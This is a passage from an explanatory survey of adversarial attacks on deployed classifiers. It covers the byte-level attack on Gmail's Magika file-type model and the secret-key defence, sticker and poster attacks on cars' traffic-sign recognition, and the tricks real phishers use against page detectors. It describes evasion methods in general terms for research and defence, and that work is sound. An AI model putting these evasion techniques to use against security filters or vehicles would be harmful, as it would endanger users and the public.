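Nasr and colleagues measure the difficulty of an attack by how many bytes the attacker has to change. Fooling a malware detector is generally easier when the attacker can change more of the file, so a model that fails after 13 bytes are changed is very fragile. The count also lets them compare defences. Thirteen bytes are about four millionths of a three-megabyte file, but 0.85% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. Attacks on other kinds of model change a similar proportion of the input.

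But an attacker can change far more than 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changeable bytes near the start of the file, so a defence that withstands 50 changes could still fail against 500.

### From a wrong label to a delivered file

Anyone can email an attachment to a Gmail user, but Gmail's other checks made it harder to get the file to Magika. Gmail refused any file whose name ended in .exe, the usual extension for Windows programs. It also seemed to send every file with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output. These rules are much simpler than a neural network, but changing a few bytes inside a file doesn't affect them. For the demonstration to work, the researchers had to remove the file's extension and get the file past Gmail's older type detectors.

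The researchers used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, so that the signature check would not catch it. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account the researchers controlled. They had asked the Gmail team for permission in advance and did not target any outside users.

Delivering a file helps an attacker only if the recipient can open it. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the PDF opened normally without its extension. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back, and some people would be wary of a file without one. The attack was therefore useful to a criminal, but less useful than delivering an ordinary-looking attachment.

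All five conditions from the first section held for this file. Magika misclassified a working malicious PDF, and the public parameters let the attacker find the changes that caused the error. The attacker could deliver the file by email and stood to gain if the recipient opened it, and no other safeguard stopped the file.

One delivered file shows that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. The account of the demonstration also gives no result for the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged. That comparison would have shown how much of the attack's success came from fooling Magika.

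The demonstration also does not show that Gmail was safer before it adopted Magika. Attackers could already fool hand-written rules, sometimes with simpler changes, and without Magika millions of Office files a day would have missed their specialised scanner. The filter was still weaker than its other parts would suggest, because even a good PDF scanner cannot protect against a PDF that never reaches it.

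### Defences an attacker can reproduce

Google couldn't take back a model people had already downloaded, but it could run a different one in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the private model differ from the public one. They assumed the attacker knew the defence and had the public code and similar training data, but lacked the private model's parameters and any secret settings. The attacker would therefore have to train substitute models and rely on a transfer attack.

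The simplest defence was to retrain the same model design from a different random starting point. An attack developed on one substitute model then succeeded only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% for a white-box attack. The attacker could bring the success rate back up by training several substitutes and searching for changes that fooled all of them, and even one extra substitute improved the attack noticeably.

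Giving the private model a different architecture had a similar effect. Attacks developed on a single substitute model became less effective, but using a varied set of substitutes restored much of their effectiveness.

The researchers also shifted each of Magika's three segments by up to a few hundred bytes in the private model and kept the new positions secret. The attacker then trained up to 4,096 substitute models with randomly chosen segments, and the attack's success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could query the private model needed less computing because its outputs helped narrow down the secret positions.

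Another defence, similarity unpairing, targets the cause of transfer, which is the likeness between different models' gradients. The defender adjusts the public model to minimise

classification loss + λ · (similarity between its gradient and the private model's)

The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and λ sets its weight. The adjusted public model stayed accurate, and attacks on it transferred less well to the private one. But an attacker who knew about the procedure could use it to produce more substitutes, and attacks developed on those needed to change far fewer bytes.

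These defences leave the model's errors in place and make them harder to find, whereas adversarial training tries to remove them. Nasr and colleagues trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each model became more robust to attacks within its training limit, but attacks that altered more bytes succeeded almost every time.

The protection also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit. The smaller drop triples the number of errors. If Gmail's attachments resembled the test files, it would add 2 billion errors for every 100 billion attachments.

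Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence further, but their experiment was a limited test of adversarial training. They generated the altered files by attacking the public model. Adversarial training usually attacks the model being trained, which might have produced a more robust model.

### The secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted borrows from AES, a widely used encryption method. AES splits data into 16-byte blocks and uses a secret key to scramble each one through repeated rounds of substitution, shuffling and mixing. Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. With full encryption, changing one bit of a block would unpredictably change the whole encrypted block, and a neural network would struggle to find any pattern. Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round, which disguises the bytes but leaves enough structure for the network to learn file types. They train the private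 model on the scrambled bytes.

The attacker can still choose a file's bytes, but can't tell what the private model will receive after the key scrambles them. A change that fools a substitute trained with one key produces a different input for a model trained with another. Training more substitutes also helps less than before, because a few thousand can cover the plausible ways of choosing three segments from a file but not the possible keys.

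To test this, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Changing 50 bytes fooled the private model 20% of the time, though some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors rather than transfer. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file. One round has little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduce it considerably. Nasr and colleagues report that Gmail now uses the defence and that none of the attacks they described still works against the deployed system.

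The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, described in the first section. The researchers published the method and its code, and the method's strength depends only on the key.

The attacker's success rate fell from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50, but not entirely because of the key. Only the first attacker had the model's parameters, and withholding them had already reduced the success rate, at least against attackers with few substitute models. It is fairer to compare the key with the secret choice of bytes, because in both tests the attacker trained hundreds or thousands of substitutes. The secret choice of bytes failed against a large enough set of substitutes, while the key held up against 512.

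The key hides the model's errors without removing them. Someone who stole the key and the parameters could still run a white-box attack. Enough random changes can also cause errors, and an attacker needs no substitute models to make them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works directly on the private model does better than one who relies on transfer. An attacker can learn something about Gmail's model by opening a second account and checking which files arrive, but this reveals much less than the model's output would.

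A 20% success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, since sending another email takes almost no effort. If ten altered versions of a file each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a file on which one attack fails may also be harder to disguise with the next.

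### The weakest link and the public model

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the filter. They don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples. Their engineering goal is sensible, but they measured only how hard Magika is to fool, so they can't show that some other part is now weaker.

Attackers have easier ways to evade scanning. SC Media's *SVG attachments used in widespread phishing campaign* describes about 26,600 emails that reached more than 5,500 organisations between June and August 2026. Their attachments evaded initial scanning because the senders had falsely declared them as plain text. Some researchers argue that real attackers don't compute gradients, and Nasr and colleagues report no criminal use of their attack.

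Every defence they tested changes the model or its input. A mail service could also change what happens after an error, for example by running several scanners when the service's type detectors disagree about a file's type. That would use some of the computing that routing saves, but it would help even when an attacker fooled Magika.

Publishing Magika gave attackers the parameters of a model that was protecting Gmail. Nasr and colleagues accept that this may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their own work is only modest evidence of that benefit, and a discovery by outsiders would have been stronger evidence. They worked at Google and received the test files directly from Magika's creators, so they could presumably have studied the model even if it had been private.

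The public model has many other users. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month, and the project's code page, Google's *Magika*, lists VirusTotal and the threat-sharing site abuse.ch among the services that use it. Gmail's secret key doesn't protect any of them. Organisations can use the published code to train their own model with their own key, but Google hasn't released its training data, so they would first have to collect millions of files.

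For many users this isn't worth the trouble. A programmer whose text editor relies on Magika loses little if someone tricks it into colouring a file as the wrong language. But a company that uses the public model to choose scanners for incoming mail has the same problem Gmail had, unless other checks catch misrouted files.

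## Why attackers of traffic-sign recognition do not need small perturbations

In the Gmail attack, changing only a few bytes helped the attacker because the file still had to open. Researchers have more often illustrated the danger of small changes with traffic signs, since a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign could kill someone. But a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can do it in many ways, most of which involve large changes. This is a serious objection to treating robustness against small perturbations as a measure of security.

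### The stop-sign experiments

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known physical attack. Attacking a real sign is harder than attacking an image file because a camera may not register a change of a few brightness levels, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the sign looks different from each distance and angle.

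Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, searches for a single pattern δ that works in many photographs of the same sign. It minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + printing penalty + average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

y* is the label the attacker wants, and the loss J is low when the classifier f outputs it. The researchers photographed the sign from different positions and in different light, and added artificially altered copies. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign as it appears in photograph i. The mask M confines the changes to certain parts of the sign, in shapes that resemble graffiti. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the changes small, and the printing penalty discourages colours that a printer can't produce.

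In the main experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 17 common American road signs, and it reached 91% accuracy on test images. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled all 15 photographs "Speed Limit 45". Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" produced that label in 10 of 15 photographs. The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the first set of stickers, it output "Speed Limit 45" for 84.8% of those frames.

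The experiments showed that an attack can survive printing, changes of angle and a moving camera, but they showed much less about how it would affect a car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew it fully, and no vehicle acted on its output. They also cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With random cropping, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time and some wrong label about 90% of the time. A car needs a detector, which finds signs in the whole scene as well as naming them. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues found that the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of RP2 did fool one.

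### Easier ways to hide a sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why an attacker would put adversarial stickers on a stop sign when simpler attacks are available. Designing the stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on the model in a real car. Anyone can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every model, in any light and from any angle.

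A more robust classifier doesn't help when there is no sign to classify. Carmakers have to plan for this anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions lack a sign they should have. They also have to plan for pedestrians wearing T-shirts printed with road signs, and for detectors that miss a few ordinary signs. A car that can cope with all this also has some protection against stickers, however robust its model is. In terms of the five conditions in the first section, another part of the system prevents the attack's result.

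One weakness of the reply is that people notice a fallen sign. Human drivers slow down, and someone reports it. Stickers that pass for graffiti might stay up for months and affect only the cars that misread them. A false speed limit could also be harder for a car to handle than a missing stop sign, if the car's map lists the stop sign but the car has no reason to doubt the new limit. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can make an attack last longer or easier to deny. But stickers that look like graffiti can still cover much of the sign, so even an attacker who wants to be subtle does not need to keep changes within a few brightness levels.

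Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that small and large changes matter equally for security because a model cannot tell them apart. This is true of the model but not always of the whole system, which may include a guard or a driver who would notice a large change.

### Five kinds of freedom

How much an attacker can change an input depends on who else sees it and what it has to do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

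| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose, with changes that no person could detect | A stop sign with invisible alterations, though an attacker has no need to make them invisible |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
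| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or does a certain job | An email that delivers an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

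Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want to watch the match for free. A banned visitor has to look like a real person with an uncovered face, but the guards don't know what the visitor normally looks like, so the disguise can change every feature.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change would often help, but an attacker who couldn't manage one could make an obvious change or start from a different input. The Gmail attack fits this account because it was content-constrained, and the altered file only had to keep working. The search was informal, with examples the researchers call sketches, and a case may have turned up since 2018.

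The usual perturbation budget would be a poor test of whether a change is visible, even for an attacker who did need invisible changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it is a large change under every common measure of distance. Two pictures can also be at the same straight-line distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly spoiled.

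### Trying ordinary inputs until one fails

An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because every defended model made some errors on ordinary test data. Many of the defences had made those errors more frequent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a website's filter for prohibited images misses 5% of ordinary ones and 95% of those that an attacker has perturbed within some budget. Adversarial training cuts the second figure to 50% but raises the first to 13%. If each ordinary image has an independent chance p of getting through, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average:

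- original filter: 1/0.05 = 20 tries
- defended filter: 1/0.13 ≈ 7.7 tries

An attacker who uploads ten pictures has a 40% chance of getting at least one past the original filter and a 75% chance of getting at least one past the defended filter. The defended filter, though called more robust, is therefore worse at stopping an attacker who keeps uploading pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted its mistakes on Twitter, including photographs of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Presumably few of them knew anything about machine learning.

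Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence with changes larger than those it was trained to resist. Madry and colleagues had used adversarial training to protect a classifier of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Many people had tried and failed to break the defence within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit but altered only background pixels more than two steps from the digit's strokes. The digits stayed readable, but the model's robustness to this attack was 0%. In another attack, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and tried again if the model still classified the digit correctly. This took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model or its training data.

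Raising the limit on perturbation size wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit large enough to include the altered images would also include pictures of other digits, which the model should label differently. The test is harsh because the defence was designed for another purpose, and the researchers weren't surprised that it failed. But attackers could draw lines on prohibited images to get them past a website's filter, so the site's operators couldn't rely on the published robustness score.

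### Goodfellow's dissent

The paper concludes from the test-set attack that a defence that increases ordinary errors should be presumed to make a system less secure. The intuition is that a model that errs on a larger share of possible inputs can only be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors and an inventor of the fast gradient sign method, disagreed and explained his view in a separate subsection.

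He argues that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use the same ones against other models. For example, his own method produces only one altered picture for each original and perturbation budget, so its outputs are a tiny share of all possible images. Yet an undefended model misclassifies most of them, and anyone who can calculate the gradient can find them.

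This is a good reply to the image filter example. After about eight tries, the attacker has got some prohibited image through, which is enough for a troll who will settle for any of them. But someone who wants to post a particular picture of a former partner needs to get that picture through, and so needs a way to cause an error on demand. The defence makes at least one such way less reliable.

Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating the conditions they will meet in use, including how often an attacker is present. Let a be the share of the filter's inputs that come from an attacker who perturbs images within the budget. The defended filter makes fewer errors overall when

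0.13(1 − a) + 0.50a < 0.05(1 − a) + 0.95a

which holds when a is greater than about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph of this kind for real models, from work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One defended model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs, and another was never the best choice at any share. The calculation counts all errors as equally harmful and assumes that attackers use the attack in the test. Neither assumption suits a car, where one missed stop sign can do more harm than many needless stops.

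The paper's broadest conclusion is that, without certainty about the attacker's constraints and capabilities, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". This is right as a warning against treating a robustness score as proof of security. The defended filter is safer against one attacker but less safe against another, and we can't tell from the score which one it will face.

But the same reasoning counts against the paper's presumption about ordinary errors. If the value of robustness depends on the attacker, so does the value of ordinary accuracy, and a few more ordinary errors may do little harm when the attacker can't choose among inputs. It is also unreasonable to demand certainty about what attackers will do. Gmail's engineers could not know exactly what criminals would try, but they knew that an attacker can change unused bytes and can't change how a PDF reader works.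 Such partial knowledge is often enough to tell whether a defence will help, and evidence of attackers' habits, such as the phishing evidence in the next section, adds to it.

### Stickers on production cars

Gilmer and colleagues had suggested that stickers designed on a researcher's model might not work on a real vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2025). They used four cars of model year 2023 or 2024 from brands that sell well in the United States.

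The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including RP2. All three had worked on models other than the ones used to design them. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. They used a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. One car recognised both signs and the others recognised one each, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three methods and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations. They drove past the sign three times for each combination, on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have.

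Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one used RP2. That car recognised every altered speed limit sign. Stickers can therefore work reliably on a production car whose software the attacker has never seen, but an attacker can't assume they will.

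Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is how the cars store detected signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have driven past it.

This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and an attack works on each stretch with an independent probability x. Hiding a real sign requires success on every stretch, while faking a sign requires success on only one:

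chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 0.5 and m is 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of faking one is about 97%. Averaging over all frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements of printed attacks on public models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car could still detect the sign. They estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory. Eykholt and colleagues had expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames, and a success rate of 84.8% would be more than enough under that rule. But a car with memory might store the stop sign from the remaining frames.

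Memory can't fully explain the attack's failures on real cars. The only car that the stickers fooled had this kind of memory, and the only car without it recognised its sign on every run. Poor transfer from the public detectors probably explains much of the result. The test conditions also favoured the cars with memory. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, starting about 50 metres away, so the approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 miles per hour it would take less than 4 seconds, and the attack would have to work for much less time.

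### Signs that were never there

A year later, a test of fake signs on production cars was much more successful. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that a detector detects as a sign but most people don't recognize as one. They printed the patterns as posters 60 centimetres square and drove cars from two leading brands past them, ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5-kilometre-per-hour speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of the runs.

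A perturbation budget doesn't apply to these posters, because the attacker didn't start from a sign. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the patterns showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine ones. But the posters aren't subtle, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a road sign.

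The 97% result fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but it doesn't prove that memory made the difference, because Ma and colleagues used a newer method, different signs and different tests from Wang and colleagues. They also judged success by what the dashboard displayed and tested braking only in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

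*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) attacks sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which cameras can detect but people can't see. It reports high success rates on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The attacker can switch the pattern on or change it remotely. This attack can make a large change to the camera's image without a driver seeing it, so a threat model that allows only small pixel changes would exclude it.

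Researchers still use RP2 to test defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed limit sign. Four ordinary networks, each given photographs from four distances, labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and defended versions of the same networks did so in 12 of 16. The result is promising, but the test was very small. The researchers designed the bars using other models and left attacks on the defended networks to future work, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

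Fooling the model may also have no effect on the car. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry patterns that make a car's model detect stop signs. They can end the attack by walking apart. In several tests, the model often detected a stop sign but the car did not stop. The researchers don't yet know why.

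## How attackers get past phishing detectors in practice

Researchers carried out the attacks on Gmail and on traffic signs. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues wanted to learn what criminals do. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector. A phishing page is a fake website that imitates a real company's site, usually to steal passwords or card numbers.

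### Pages that drew an uncertain score

The detector passes an image of each web page to several classifiers. One identifies the logo, another compares the page's appearance with that of genuine pages, and another detects forms to fill in. The logo matters because a page that shows a bank's logo at an address the bank doesn't own is probably fake. The detector computes a score from the classifiers' outputs and blocks or allows the page accordingly. If the score is inconclusive, human analysts review the page.

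Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022 and found 9,174 pages with uncertain scores. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots to find 100 pages that could be adversarial examples. The other pages they checked were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The two then tried to work out what the attacker had done to each of the 100 pages.

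| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlapping or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several changes. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all make it harder for software to read the text in an image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Most of these changes are easy to see. As with traffic signs, attackers have no reason to keep them small, since they only have to persuade someone to type a password.

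The researchers conclude that attackers evade such detectors with some success, but their data directly show only that the pages received uncertain scores. Analysts may have blocked many of these pages, and the researchers do not report how many reached a victim. Deliberate tricks accounted for only about 2% of the pages reviewed, while ordinary changes in how websites look caused far more uncertain scores.

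### Gradients and fragile models

The paper's title means only that attackers don't use the gradient calculations behind most research attacks. The phishing pages are evidence that criminals do try to profit from models' low robustness. Blurring a logo, for example, helps a phisher because people still recognise the brand when a classifier may not.

The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is much better, though the way the researchers chose their sample weakens it. They drew it from pages the detector was uncertain about, but a successful gradient attack often produces a confident error, and the sample would have excluded any phishing page the detector confidently labelled harmless. The researchers also picked out pages by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too small to see.

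They admit that they can't rule out gradient methods, and that the only sure way to know would be to ask the attackers. In a slide from their 2023 conference talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Even calling the techniques in the table tricks means inferring what the attackers intended, as *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how people perceive such pages, points out.

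An attacker can also search for a model's errors automatically without calculating a gradient. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, suggest that a criminal could make random changes to a file, keep the change that works best and repeat. If criminals do this, the model will be no safer just because they don't compute gradients.

### Why guessing is often enough

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics partly because they can see so little of the phishing detector's output. To learn its verdict on a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Most research on black-box attacks instead assumes that the attacker gets an answer to every query.

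Facebook's defences against spam have four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. The first layer stops attackers from submitting thousands of variants in a short time, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A spammer therefore gains little if only the content classifier is easy to fool. Someone posting a forbidden picture by hand from a genuine account has a better chance of getting through, because the first three layers are unlikely to flag the post.

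Attackers also have to consider how much effort an attack takes. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example is much less work than engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Berlin was judging his own company's product, and his argument applies only to large campaigns, since an attacker who wants to deceive one particular accountant doesn't need a method that keeps working for long.

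A 2021 competition showed that skilled attackers can evade phishing detectors without gradients. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each page still looked the same in a browser but all seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished by day 12. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages and phishing.

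Researchers often compare attacks by the number of queries they use, and the winners' attack used fewer of them. A criminal paying for people's time might prefer the other attack. The contestants had an advantage over most phishers because the detectors returned a score for every attempt.

Academic research had paid phishing detectors little attention. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used image data and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. According to Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), most earlier tests of phishing detectors examined individual neural networks, which makes it hard to tell how an evasive page affects a whole detector.

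### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations should focus on accuracy instead of robustness, because attacks are unlikely, robust models make more ordinary errors, and other controls are cheaper. A revised version appeared at a 2025 AI ethics conference.

Their calculation resembles Goodfellow's comparison in the previous section. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The error rates are

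- ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
- robust model: 1 − A + z

and they are equal when z = A · p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, since even the best defended classifier on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures. But the robust model takes more computation to train. Raff and colleagues estimate 100 to more than 1,000 times as much, which looks high. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure at nine times for each training step.

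The result is most sensitive to the assumption that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth using when

p > z / (z + k(A − z))

Suppose an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and a robust one has 90%. If a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth choosing only when attackers supply more than 5.3% of inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,800. A bank could therefore have good reason to buy the robust model even if it accepts that attacks are very rare.

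Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, so that the further loss of accuracy makes the robust model ineffective. But their formula implies that robustness helps more when the ordinary model is more accurate. With equal costs, the robust model reduces the error rate by A · p − z, which increases with the ordinary model's accuracy, A.

Their argument about other controls is stronger. A company can require a credit card or a registered phone before anyone may use the model, add hand-written rules, or retrain regularly so that an attack stops working before the attacker benefits. These measures cause some inconvenience, but they don't depend on solving a problem that researchers have failed to solve for over a decade.

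The researchers rate evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic, and white-box evasion as impractical against most companies. For example, someone who can break into a hospital's computers and alter a scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the Gmail study is a counterexample to the white-box rating, because anyone could download the model's parameters.

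### Eight incidents

To test their view, Raff and colleagues re-examined case studies from ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They left out cases with no further documentation and cases in which people did everything by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. They then added some well-known examples of supposedly practical attacks, for a total of eight cases.

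| Target | What happened | What Raff and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Malware passed as harmless once it contained text from the product's list of safe programs | A more robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Attackers built a copy from data the product left in emails, then used a transfer attack | Nothing specific, since other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Safer data storage, with robustness as a second defence |
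| Translation service | Researchers trained a copy on its output | Nothing, because copying every language pair would take too much effort |
| Face recognition | A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer's identity | Cropping the picture, or a human check |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | Nothing |
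| Voice login | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Accepting only registered devices |

From these cases they conclude that robust models help most when attackers have stolen data in an earlier breach, or when a company distributes its model to customers, as antivirus companies do, and an attacker can take it apart. Magika, the file-type model that Google published, is an example of the second situation.

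The eight cases support the advice to look for a simpler control first, but they are much weaker evidence of how often attacks occur. Only the tax fraud was clearly a crime committed for money, and most of the others were academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders reported to the company. The cases also exclude attacks done by hand, which are the kind the phishing study found. A company that wants to know whether a fragile model will lose it money has no reason to ignore people who find the weakness by guessing. None of the cases involves a language-model agent, which an attacker can mislead with ordinary written instructions, as a later section describes.

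Raff and colleagues take a more cautious position than their title suggests. They say the organisations that need robustness now are governments, banks, others whose attackers stand to gain a great deal, and suppliers whose models many customers build into their own products. They advise other companies to plan for it, because if a company improves only its other security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route.

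### Practitioners and intrusion detectors

Many people who build machine learning systems share these doubts. In a 2022 survey that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about defences against these attacks, and the general response was "Why do so?" Their follow-up, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compares the assumptions in research with how companies use AI. It reports that research datasets tend to have far more features (separate input values) than deployed systems do. An attack that combines many small changes may therefore look stronger in the laboratory than it would be in use.

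Such surveys are better evidence of priorities than of risk, because developers can't say how common attacks are if they have never looked for them. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which many developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models.

The same disagreement runs through research on network intrusion detectors, which examine traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), by elShehaby and Matrawy, takes the sceptical side, especially about detectors that keep learning as traffic changes. The two have since added that outsiders can't inspect or query these detectors, and that features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. But Apruzzese and colleagues point to an attack by Nasr and others that alters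 live traffic when the attacker doesn't know which packets will come next, so even an attacker with little information can do something useful.

In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy went further in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, arguing that a well-chosen design can replace adversarial training. They tested about 2,200 configurations on one public dataset of network traffic, varying the number of layers and features and the activation function (the simple formula that each unit of a network applies to its input). The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input.

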